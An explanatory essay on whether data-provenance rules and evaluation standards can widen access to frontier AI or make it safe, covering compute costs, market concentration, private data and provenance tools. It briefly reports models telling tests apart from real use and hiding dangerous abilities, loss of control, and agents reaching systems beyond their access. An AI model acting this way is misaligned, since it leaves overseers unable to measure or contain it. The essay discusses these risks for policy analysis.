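# Can National Regulation Widen Access to Frontier AI or Make It Safe When a Few Companies Build It?

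## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest that exist at the time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many tasks, such as drafting text, writing software, answering questions and analysing images. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. The few organisations that train them are called frontier developers, and they collect much of their training data from public web pages.

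National regulators who want some control over these models most often use two tools. A data-provenance rule requires a developer to record, disclose or justify where its training data came from. An evaluation standard sets out how to test what a model can do or tends to do, so that people can judge the risk. Critics argue that these tools cannot by themselves give more people access to frontier models or make the models safe. How far they are right depends on facts about chips, laws and markets, and on what people mean by "public", "access" and "safe".

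### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, divides AI development into six stages. In the first, data collection and curation, developers copy a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from.

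Pretraining comes next. At this point the model is a very long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The U.S. Copyright Office gives a simple example in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of the use of copyrighted works in training. In the formula 2x + 5, the parameters are 2 and 5, and an input of 3 gives 11. With 4x + 7, the same input gives 19. If the training examples pair 3 with 19, a training program adjusts the parameters until the output is close to 19. A modern model has billions of parameters, which start as random numbers. As it works through the examples, the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model's task is usually to predict the next word of a text. Bengio and colleagues say that tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions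 of examples over weeks or months. People in the field call those chips, and the time on them, compute.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers train it further on specialised examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, and, in mathematics or programming, reward answers that a computer confirms are correct. They alternate training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers then build a product around the model, adding a chat window, web search or a filter that blocks harmful requests.

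A developer can release a model in several ways. It may offer the model through an app, or through a paid interface that lets other companies' software send the model requests. Either way, the weights stay with the developer or its hosting partners, who can watch for abuse and withdraw the service. The developer may instead publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Bengio and colleagues see large benefits in this for researchers and poorer organisations, but nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Staged access falls between these options, giving selected users the model, or its riskier functions, first and under conditions. After release, the developer monitors use and updates the product.

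Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the answers of a stronger one, is cheaper. It spreads existing capability, sometimes from models whose owners keep the weights secret, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because the stronger model must already exist.

### Public data are not the same as free data

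Publicly available data means material that anyone can reach online, whether or not its owners allow copying. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) describes a "digital commons" from which developers get this data. It includes Wikipedia, public software repositories and images under open licences, as well as Reddit discussions and articles in *The Guardian*, which private organisations host but the public can read. It excludes Facebook posts because outsiders cannot scrape them. Developers have used people's judgements on these sites as well as their words. The builders of WebText, a dataset behind OpenAI's GPT models, used the scores that Reddit users give one another's posts to decide which pages to include.

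Huang and Siddarth argue that much of a model's value comes from the commons, and they worry that the profits may go disproportionately to the companies that train and sell models. They acknowledge that ordinary users also benefit, including some who wrote material in the commons, and they leave open whether the companies owe anyone direct compensation.

A work can be publicly available and still under copyright, as a newspaper article on an open website is. The US Copyright Office says such works are not merely "data", because they embody creative expression that the law protects. Dozens of American lawsuits, pending when the Office wrote in May 2025, concern whether training needs the owners' consent or falls under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*,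 pointed out a footnote in which the Office wrote that "publicly available" is not synonymous with "authorized". Anyone can reach the books on pirate sites, but the Office thinks fair use is unlikely to cover a company that takes material from such a site to generate competing work for profit.

Huang and Siddarth thought in 2023 that most AI training was probably fair use, but they had doubts about image models that copy an artist's style. Two years later, the Office concluded that some training would qualify and some would not, depending on the facts. European law instead allows text and data mining under conditions. The European Commission asks developers for a public summary of their training data, which describes the sources without including the data themselves. Its *General FAQ* explains that this summary should help rights holders assess how far developers have respected those conditions.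 The summary lists all large publicly available datasets, so rights can still be at issue when a dataset is public.

### Four things that people call democratising AI

Companies often promise to "democratise" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings that AI companies give the word.

Democratising *use* means making the technology easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or, in some regions, a working internet connection. Democratising *development* means letting more people help to design and build models. A company can do this by sharing a model's weights, and a government can do it by paying for computing time. For example, the company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers to build the language model BLOOM, with funding from the French government. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money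 that AI earns. Taxes could do this, as could a "windfall clause", a company's binding commitment to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about who may use, build and share AI and on what terms, for example through ordinary legislation or citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot.

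A policy can serve one of these aims and damage another. Seger and colleagues point out that people can easily turn drug-design software to finding toxins for chemical weapons, while few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it directly. Suppose a citizens' assembly votes to license such software only to approved laboratories. Governance becomes more democratic because the public made the decision, but use narrows, and so does development, since outside programmers can no longer take the model apart and improve it. Patients might still get the drugs as widely as before.

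Seger and colleagues give governance priority in such conflicts. They argue that wider use or development is good only where it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, and that democratic processes are the best way to find out whether it does. They would prefer that people who simply mean "available to everyone" say "broad accessibility" and not refer to democracy. One difficulty with their position, which they partly concede, is that existing legislatures and regulators can decide only within the borders of democratic societies, while a model's effects spread further.

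Critics who say regulation leaves access narrow usually mean access to using AI or to developing it. People can gain the first without the second, since using a frontier model doesn't make them able to train one. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, though they think the rate of use probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

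### Three meanings of "safe"

A "safe" model may mean one that behaves as intended. Bengio and colleagues list ordinary ways models fail to do so, including inventing facts, writing faulty code and giving misleading advice. The risk is greater with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser with little supervision, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. The most extreme failure is loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

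Or the speaker may mean that the model is hard to misuse. Criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail, and state-linked attackers use it in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. A model that behaves exactly as its designers planned can still be dangerous in this sense, because the more reliably it follows instructions, the more it helps a criminal who uses it.

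In the third sense, a model is safe if its developer contains it, so that no one steals the weights and no agent gets into systems its operators haven't given it access to. Seger and colleagues report that in 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them within about a week, and anyone could download a copy. Developers that publish their weights give up containment deliberately. Containment also matters before release, because developers use new models inside their own companies, where outsiders see very little.

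Bengio and colleagues sort the risks slightly differently. They count loss of control as a kind of malfunction and add a category of systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened independent judgement, which falls outside all three meanings. But keeping containment separate is useful for discussing regulation, because the remedies differ. For example, testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't measure how well the company guards its servers.

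### The argument in four premises

With those terms fixed, the argument runs like this:

1. The scarce inputs to a frontier model are not the public data.
2. Data-provenance rules do not move the scarce inputs.
3. Tests alone do not secure safety.
4. One country's law stops at its borders.

The claim is that provenance rules and evaluation standards used by a national regulator do not by themselves widen access to frontier models or make them safe.

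Supporters can cite Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), *If open source is to win, it must go public*, on which inputs are scarce. The paper lists capital, large computing clusters, skilled engineers, and the private records of how users respond to a model, which companies collect and rarely share. It also lists the computing needed for inference, meaning each use of the finished model. Huang and Siddarth call high-quality data a key bottleneck, but they disagree less than they seem to, because they mean carefully cleaned data and expert feedback, which access to web pages doesn't provide. Still, the premise would be weaker if cleaned or licensed data turned out to be as hard to get as chips.

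Whether the premise about provenance rules holds depends on what a rule requires. A public list of data sources gives rivals no chips or money. Huang and Siddarth propose a stronger measure, a norm or rule that companies contribute high-quality datasets to a shared pool, and they expect it to increase competition. They also warn that a strict copyright regime could instead favour companies that already own large private collections over smaller ones that train on the open web.

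The word "alone" matters in the premise about tests because a test can reveal a danger, but somebody must then have the power and the will to fix the model or keep it off the market. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Somebody who rejects this premise would have to show either that good tests lead to repairs without further compulsion, or that evaluation rules already include the necessary powers.

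The premise about borders affects some countries more than others. A developer's home state, the country where it is based, has direct legal power over it that other governments lack. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. A country with no frontier developer of its own can set conditions for selling in its market, but has no comparable power over what happens in a laboratory abroad. The premise therefore matters to the United States chiefly because of developers and users elsewhere, while for most other countries it concerns nearly every frontier model they use.

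The argument's conclusion about access goes beyond its premises, because it assumes that access cannot widen unless the scarce inputs change hands. That is plausible for development, since nobody can train a frontier model without compute, but much less plausible for use, because a company can cut its prices or offer a free service while keeping all its chips. Tan and colleagues consider the view that the market already supplies cheap access in this way. They reply that the companies can take it back, and cite Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which ended the free version of its Qwen Code programming tool in April 2026. So they want access that lasts and that the public has some say over, which is a more demanding standard than a low price.

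### A weak claim and a strong one

People confuse the conclusion above, that provenance rules and evaluation standards are not enough by themselves, with the stronger claim that no national regulation of any kind can help.

One national law that measurably widened access or reduced a serious risk would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. The weak claim is false only if provenance rules and evaluation standards are enough without other laws, public money or agreements between states. This makes it easy to defend, perhaps too easy, because few regulators have promised that disclosure and testing would suffice. It becomes interesting when governments act as if these tools were enough, or when someone uses it to suggest that the tools achieve nothing, a further claim that does not follow.

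Tan and colleagues state the weak claim most plainly: "Regulation is essential, but it is not sufficient." They argue that regulation can curb harmful conduct but does little to guarantee that people can get and use the models. Their remedy is public AI, meaning compute, data or models that public bodies fund and govern and that the public can use. The paper should carry less weight as evidence because it is mainly about the limits of open-source AI and discusses regulation in only one paragraph, and because its first two authors belong to the Public AI Network, an organisation with a stake in the remedy. The same two had earlier written *An Alternative to Regulation* with others (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023). Its title sounds like the strong claim, but the paper describes public AI as a complement to regulation as well as an alternative.

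Ramzanali and Lenhart favor more regulation, but they too reach a version of the weak claim. They write that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today but will be wholly incomplete", because the same companies draw on older markets in data, cloud computing and search that the United States never properly regulated. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

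Others put more trust in rules aimed at the developers themselves. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An Illinois law will require developers to hire independent auditors, and California is preparing to designate and oversee independent verifiers, which check developers' safety claims. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities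 law under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AI has no equivalent of either.

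## If the training data are public, why do so few companies build frontier models?

Thousands of universities, companies and governments could download the same public web pages, yet only a handful of organisations train frontier models. According to the argument's first premise, this is because the scarce inputs are chips, money, skilled staff and proprietary data. Whether the premise holds depends partly on how closed the field is, which varies with whether one counts the owners of the chips, the developers that use them, or the companies that release models.

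### Who owns the chips, who uses them and who releases models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter announcing the underlying dataset gave lower figures, about two-thirds and about 60%. The exact share is uncertain, but it rose in both versions.

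Epoch AI counts chips in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, so a million Google chips that are 2.3 times as fast count as 2.3 million H100s. Its estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and assign rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out.

Owning chips on a vast scale has therefore been neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Oracle mainly rents its chips to others, and Epoch thinks the AI laboratories inside Amazon and Microsoft are much less advanced than those inside Google and Meta.

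For use, the best source is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
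| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because Epoch has to guess how those companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses, such as choosing advertisements. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres for three years running. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a newcomer that matched OpenAI's 2023 level today would still be far behind.

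The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, universities built one, and collaborations and other organisations built the remaining seven. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The United States had 50, China 30, South Korea 5 and Europe 2. Epoch's staff choose the "notable" models by hand, for reasons that include historical importance and citations as well as performance. Many of the models were never near the frontier, so these counts overstate how crowded it is.

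The AI supply chain is most concentrated at the chip stage. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's.

### What one training run costs

The clearest reason for the small number of developers is the price of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate it with a short formula:

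**cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) ÷ 3,600 × price per chip-hour**

Operations are the additions and multiplications that training requires. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Dividing by 3,600 turns seconds into hours.

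Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure it labels "speculative". Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is the same for Nvidia's H100 and the related H800, and assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining. At 35%, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run would take about 1.4 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $800 million.

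That total is an estimate, and probably too high. Epoch AI separately estimated 246 million chip-hours from xAI's statements about training its previous model. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, this comes to about $490 million. The two calculations agree on the number of operations only if xAI's chips ran at about 57% of their peak. Denain and Wu chose their lower range for H800s, which exchange data more slowly than H100s, so a higher figure for xAI is reasonable. But xAI's statements were vague, and nobody outside the company has seen the accounts.

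Rental prices can also overstate what developers spend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that, for earlier models, cloud prices gave totals about twice as high as a method based on hardware costs, because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. The choice of method makes little difference for Grok 4, because Epoch again got about $490 million when it counted electricity and the wear on purchased chips.

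The raw data cost far less. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages that anyone can download for free, paying only for storage and processing. If one crawl takes up about 100 terabytes compressed, and storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month, keeping it costs about $2,000 a month. These are round numbers for illustration, and a developer would want many crawls and would spend much more on cleaning them. But even a thousand times $2,000 is $2 million, less than half of one percent of Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

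Grok 4 is at the expensive end of frontier models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, used about an eighth as many operations, yet it scored slightly higher on Epoch's overall measure of capability. That estimate is also speculative, but it suggests that more chips alone aren't enough to reach the frontier, and that some developers know how to use them better.

### Why large developers have an advantage

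The training run is also only part of the expense. Before it begins, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training examples and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which the final runs of released models took 9.6%. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than computing operations, but at all three the final run cost much less than the whole process of developing a model.

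These are fixed costs, meaning they don't depend on how many people use the model. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion on research and training, and one has a billion users while the other has ten million. The larger spends $5 per user and the smaller $500. The larger can therefore charge less, or earn more and put the money into the next model. Economists call this an economy of scale. In extreme cases it leads to a natural monopoly, where a single company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could.

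Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to an extra customer, but AI doesn't quite fit that pattern. Copying a finished model to another server is nearly free, while each answer it gives takes chips and electricity. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and doing research and training. A developer has to pay for more chips as it gains users, which limits how far the largest developer can undercut the rest.

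### Capital and staff

A newcomer needs to raise money long before it earns any. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Renting lets a developer avoid most of that initial outlay, and it is how OpenAI and Anthropic grew without owning many chips, but compute is still expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Supply is also tight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year by May, and attributes this mostly to demand from these two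 companies.

Investors must also tolerate large losses. Epoch AI cites December 2025 projections, which Anthropic considered optimistic, that the company would lose $5.2 billion that year on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. The case supports that conclusion well for companies whose sales are multiplying, as Anthropic's were, but is weak evidence about a company that has no customers yet.

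Skilled staff are also scarce. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training costs found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, hardware 47–67% and energy 2–6%. These shares have probably shifted since, because compute budgets have grown so fast. But Meta's behaviour in late 2025 suggests that people were still hard to replace. Although Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and personally delivered soup to some of them.

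These people are worth so much partly because they know which methods work, and companies publish less and less about this. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the size of the training datasets for several of their largest models. A university can still learn from published papers, but at the frontier it has to rediscover much of what a few hundred employees already know.

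### Data that are not public

Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, makes the fullest case that private data matter. Courtney Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against monopolies, and she sorts the data behind AI into four kinds:

- a company's own data and what its users produce, such as search queries, posts and usage records;
- data that it licenses from others, such as a newspaper's archive;
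- material from the open web, some of it under copyright;
- synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves.

Radsch argues that a large company's advantage comes from combining these kinds of data. Google has fifteen products with more than 500 million users each. It can train models on what people do in one product, put the models into the others, and learn from how people respond. Each round produces data that outsiders can't collect. Google also trains on YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, while telling other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms of service.

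Licences could widen the gap, because only rich companies can afford many of them. Radsch describes deals worth $60 million that the discussion site Reddit struck with Google and OpenAI. Reddit then blocked other search engines' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, so for a time only Google's search engine could index it. But Radsch's review of licensing deals found that genuine exclusivity is "extraordinarily rare", and she concedes that licensed data are unlikely to be decisive as long as several companies can buy them. She worries instead about less obvious ties, such as when a publisher receives part of its payment as credits that it can spend only on the buyer's cloud service.

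Some companies have better access to the open web than others. A website that refuses Google's AI crawling risks losing its place in Google's search results, so many owners feel they have to allow it, but they can block a start-up's crawler without that risk. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of the world's web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default. Where the law on copying is unsettled, a company that can afford years of litigation has an advantage over one that can't. Microsoft and Google also promise to cover business customers against copyright claims over their AI products, which a small developer could hardly match.

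Radsch cites critics of this view who argue that competitors can often substitute one dataset for another and that user data alone don't lead to dominance. Lasting dominance is more likely when a product learns both from each user's own history and from all its users together, as a recommendation service does. Radsch offers a framework for investigating market power but doesn't measure how much private data improve a model, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

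Some evidence suggests that careful work on ordinary data can close part of the gap. Stanford HAI points to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. Its developers removed duplicates and selected better text, and got what Stanford HAI calls comparable results on several tests. That description is generous, since Stanford HAI's own chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% on a well-known mathematics examination and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%.

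Public data may also run short. In one set of projections cited by Stanford HAI, Epoch estimates that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pretraining, although they help in post-training. Companies have responded by buying access to private material, as Amazon did with *The New York Times* in May 2025. If the projections are right, data will become scarcer and the valuable data will be private. That would strengthen the first premise as worded, but it would be wrong to conclude that data no longer matter.

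### Training environments and existing products

Developers also train models in simulated workplaces called training environments, such as a copy of an online shop or a software project with a bug. The model tries to complete a task there, a program scores the result, and training reinforces whatever worked. Someone has to design each task and a scoring method that the model can't cheat, and the model has to attempt the tasks many times. These attempts take a lot of chip time because chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed in this kind of training than in pretraining, as Denain and Wu assume in their estimates.

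A newcomer can write its own environments without anyone's permission, but it can't get search logs or private messages that way. Radsch likewise distinguishes data from simulations and rule-based systems, and notes that they may affect competition differently. So building environments probably depends on money and skill. A large company still has one advantage, because it can watch how millions of customers use its products and copy the tasks they find useful.

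Finally, a company that already has customers can offer them a model immediately. Radsch reports that by the end of 2025 more than 60% of Google searches showed an AI-written summary by default. The cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so they profit even when customers choose a rival's model.

But distribution explains who keeps users better than it explains who builds frontier models. OpenAI had no mass-market product before ChatGPT, and Anthropic had no consumer business to build on. Microsoft and Amazon had plenty of customers, money and chips, but their own labs still trail.

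### How closely others follow

Not everyone outside the leading group has fallen further and further behind, so these obstacles can be overcome. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose weights the developer does not release. From January 2026 to late May, the open models were an average of four months behind. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google had passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro the previous November.

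The four-month figure is only a rough measure of the gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that a single average is misleading because the gap moves in cycles. One laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, such as models that reason step by step, and then others work out how it was done and catch up. If so, a narrow gap may mean only that nobody has made a big advance recently.

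Most of the strong followers are Chinese. Nathan Lambert writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the open models people had been talking about over the previous year all came from China, whereas before that they were almost always Meta's. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks. Europe offers much less evidence that anyone can follow. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, but Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 includes only one from France and one from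 Britain.

Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than an eightieth of Grok 4's figure. It scored about the same as Grok 4 had six months earlier. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the formula above gives a cost of about $13 million for Kimi K2.5's final run. The ends of Denain and Wu's ranges give $7 million to $33 million. These figures assume that Moonshot used chips of the same speed.

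Followers save partly by drawing on the leaders' work. A follower knows which ideas succeeded and can skip many failed experiments. It can also distil a leader's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax did this by extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic is a competitor with a reason to complain, and Denain and Wu draw conclusions cautiously. They expected that followers, needing fewer experiments, would use a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't.

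Some observers think the leaders' advantage is fading. Fast Company Middle East quotes Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "I do think the moat is shrinking". Epoch AI's measurements don't clearly support him, since the gap between open and closed models grew a little between late 2025 and mid-2026. They do indicate that the gap is short, and that several companies with far less compute have kept it short. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) combined.

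The leading developers probably don't control most of the world's AI chips either. Epoch estimated in May that the five in the table probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, though it called its estimates more tentative than usual. The medians from September add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the total if about 16 million were in operation, and just over half if there were 12 million, Epoch's most cautious assumption. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and biology models, and companies running open-weight models. But start-ups can't use the chips that Meta already uses to recommend videos, and the big cloud companies that own most of the chips decide whom to rent to and at what price.

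### Monopoly, oligopoly or contested leadership?

The lead in frontier AI has changed hands too often for any one company to hold a monopoly. On Epoch's index, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI regained it in December with GPT-5.2, Google took it back in February 2026, and OpenAI recovered it in March. Some of these margins were tiny. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about a quarter of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so the two companies are better described as level. Anthropic was close behind throughout. Chip manufacturing is the part of the industry that comes close to a monopoly.

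"Oligopoly", a market with a few large sellers, fits much better. These sellers also depend on each other in unusual ways. Google competes with Anthropic and supplies much of its compute. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, and it also rents capacity to Google. Competition authorities usually look at mergers, but these arrangements are relevant to them too because they can tie companies together without a merger.

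Economies of scale haven't produced a single winner, partly because a leading model becomes ordinary within a year. Its developer has to pay the fixed costs again for each new model, and rivals get a new opportunity each time. But this rapid turnover also keeps outsiders away, since one successful model isn't enough to stay competitive.

Competitors are closer to the leading AI companies in capability than in revenue. Epoch's survey of Chinese AI companies found that the six leading ones earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices explain part of the gap. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Revenue therefore understates how many people use competitors' models, but earning less leaves these companies with less money to develop their next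 models.

The group could still shrink. In an illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and increased their holdings a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch calls this naive, and a shortage of chips or impatient investors could slow the companies first. Still, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. On the other hand, Epoch projects that about 30 models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training by the start of 2027. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. That threshold is fixed, however, while frontier models keep using more compute.

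So the first premise is right about what it takes to lead, though it should count private data among the scarce inputs. It is less accurate about what it takes to follow. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research compute over a year, which a medium-sized government or a large company could afford. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

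## What do data-provenance rules require, and do they widen access?

Most supporters of data-provenance rules want writers and artists to be able to find out whether a company copied their work, and researchers to know what a model learned from. The rules also affect access, even though public web pages are the cheapest input to a frontier model, because they change what it costs to collect training data lawfully and who can afford to do so.

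### How people record where data came from

In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) surveyed the tools that could track a picture from a photographer's website into a model, and found weaknesses in all of them.

An artist's software can attach a cryptographically signed record to a picture, describing who made it and how. Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other companies designed the specification for these records, called C2PA. If somebody alters the file, the signature no longer matches and a checking program detects the change. But the record only establishes where the picture came from, not whether the artist allows training on it. It also applies to a single file, while developers train on compilations of millions.

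She can also ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should leave alone. Major search engines have historically respected these files, but crawlers can ignore them. She also can't use the file to allow non-commercial models and refuse the rest. If she posts the picture on somebody else's site, the site's owner controls the file. A registry of people who refuse training is another option, but she has to enter her work and developers have to check it.

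Next, somebody copies the picture into a dataset. A careful compiler fills in a datasheet, a standard form that records who collected the data, where it came from, its purpose and any known biases. One such form, the Data Nutrition Label, has 55 questions, most with free-text answers that a program can't easily search. The compiler may also add a licence tag, a short label such as "non-commercial use only". On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets, volunteers write much of this documentation, and Longpre and colleagues found that it is often wrong.

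The last step, when developers merge hundreds of datasets into one, does the most damage. The merged set should carry the strictest licence of any of its parts, but nobody can tell which that is unless every part is correctly tagged. The original information is often lost in the merger.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that no complete system for provenance existed, only partial tools that don't work together. They compared three large libraries of data to show the trade-off between breadth and detail. Common Crawl covers the web widely and accurately but records little beyond each page, its address and the time it was collected. Hugging Face's coverage is broad but uneven. The Data Provenance Initiative has detailed and accurate records because experts check them by hand, which limits how many datasets it can cover. The initiative is their own project, so they had some interest in the result,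 although they are open about the initiative's small scale.

The main change since 2024 has been legal, with European law now requiring developers to respect opt-outs. Cloudflare's default blocking, which stops crawlers at the network, also lets some site owners enforce a refusal. Technical gaps remain, and in the autumn of 2026 the European Commission was still asking for views on a standard opt-out format and a central register of opt-outs, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026).

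### What the European Union and California require

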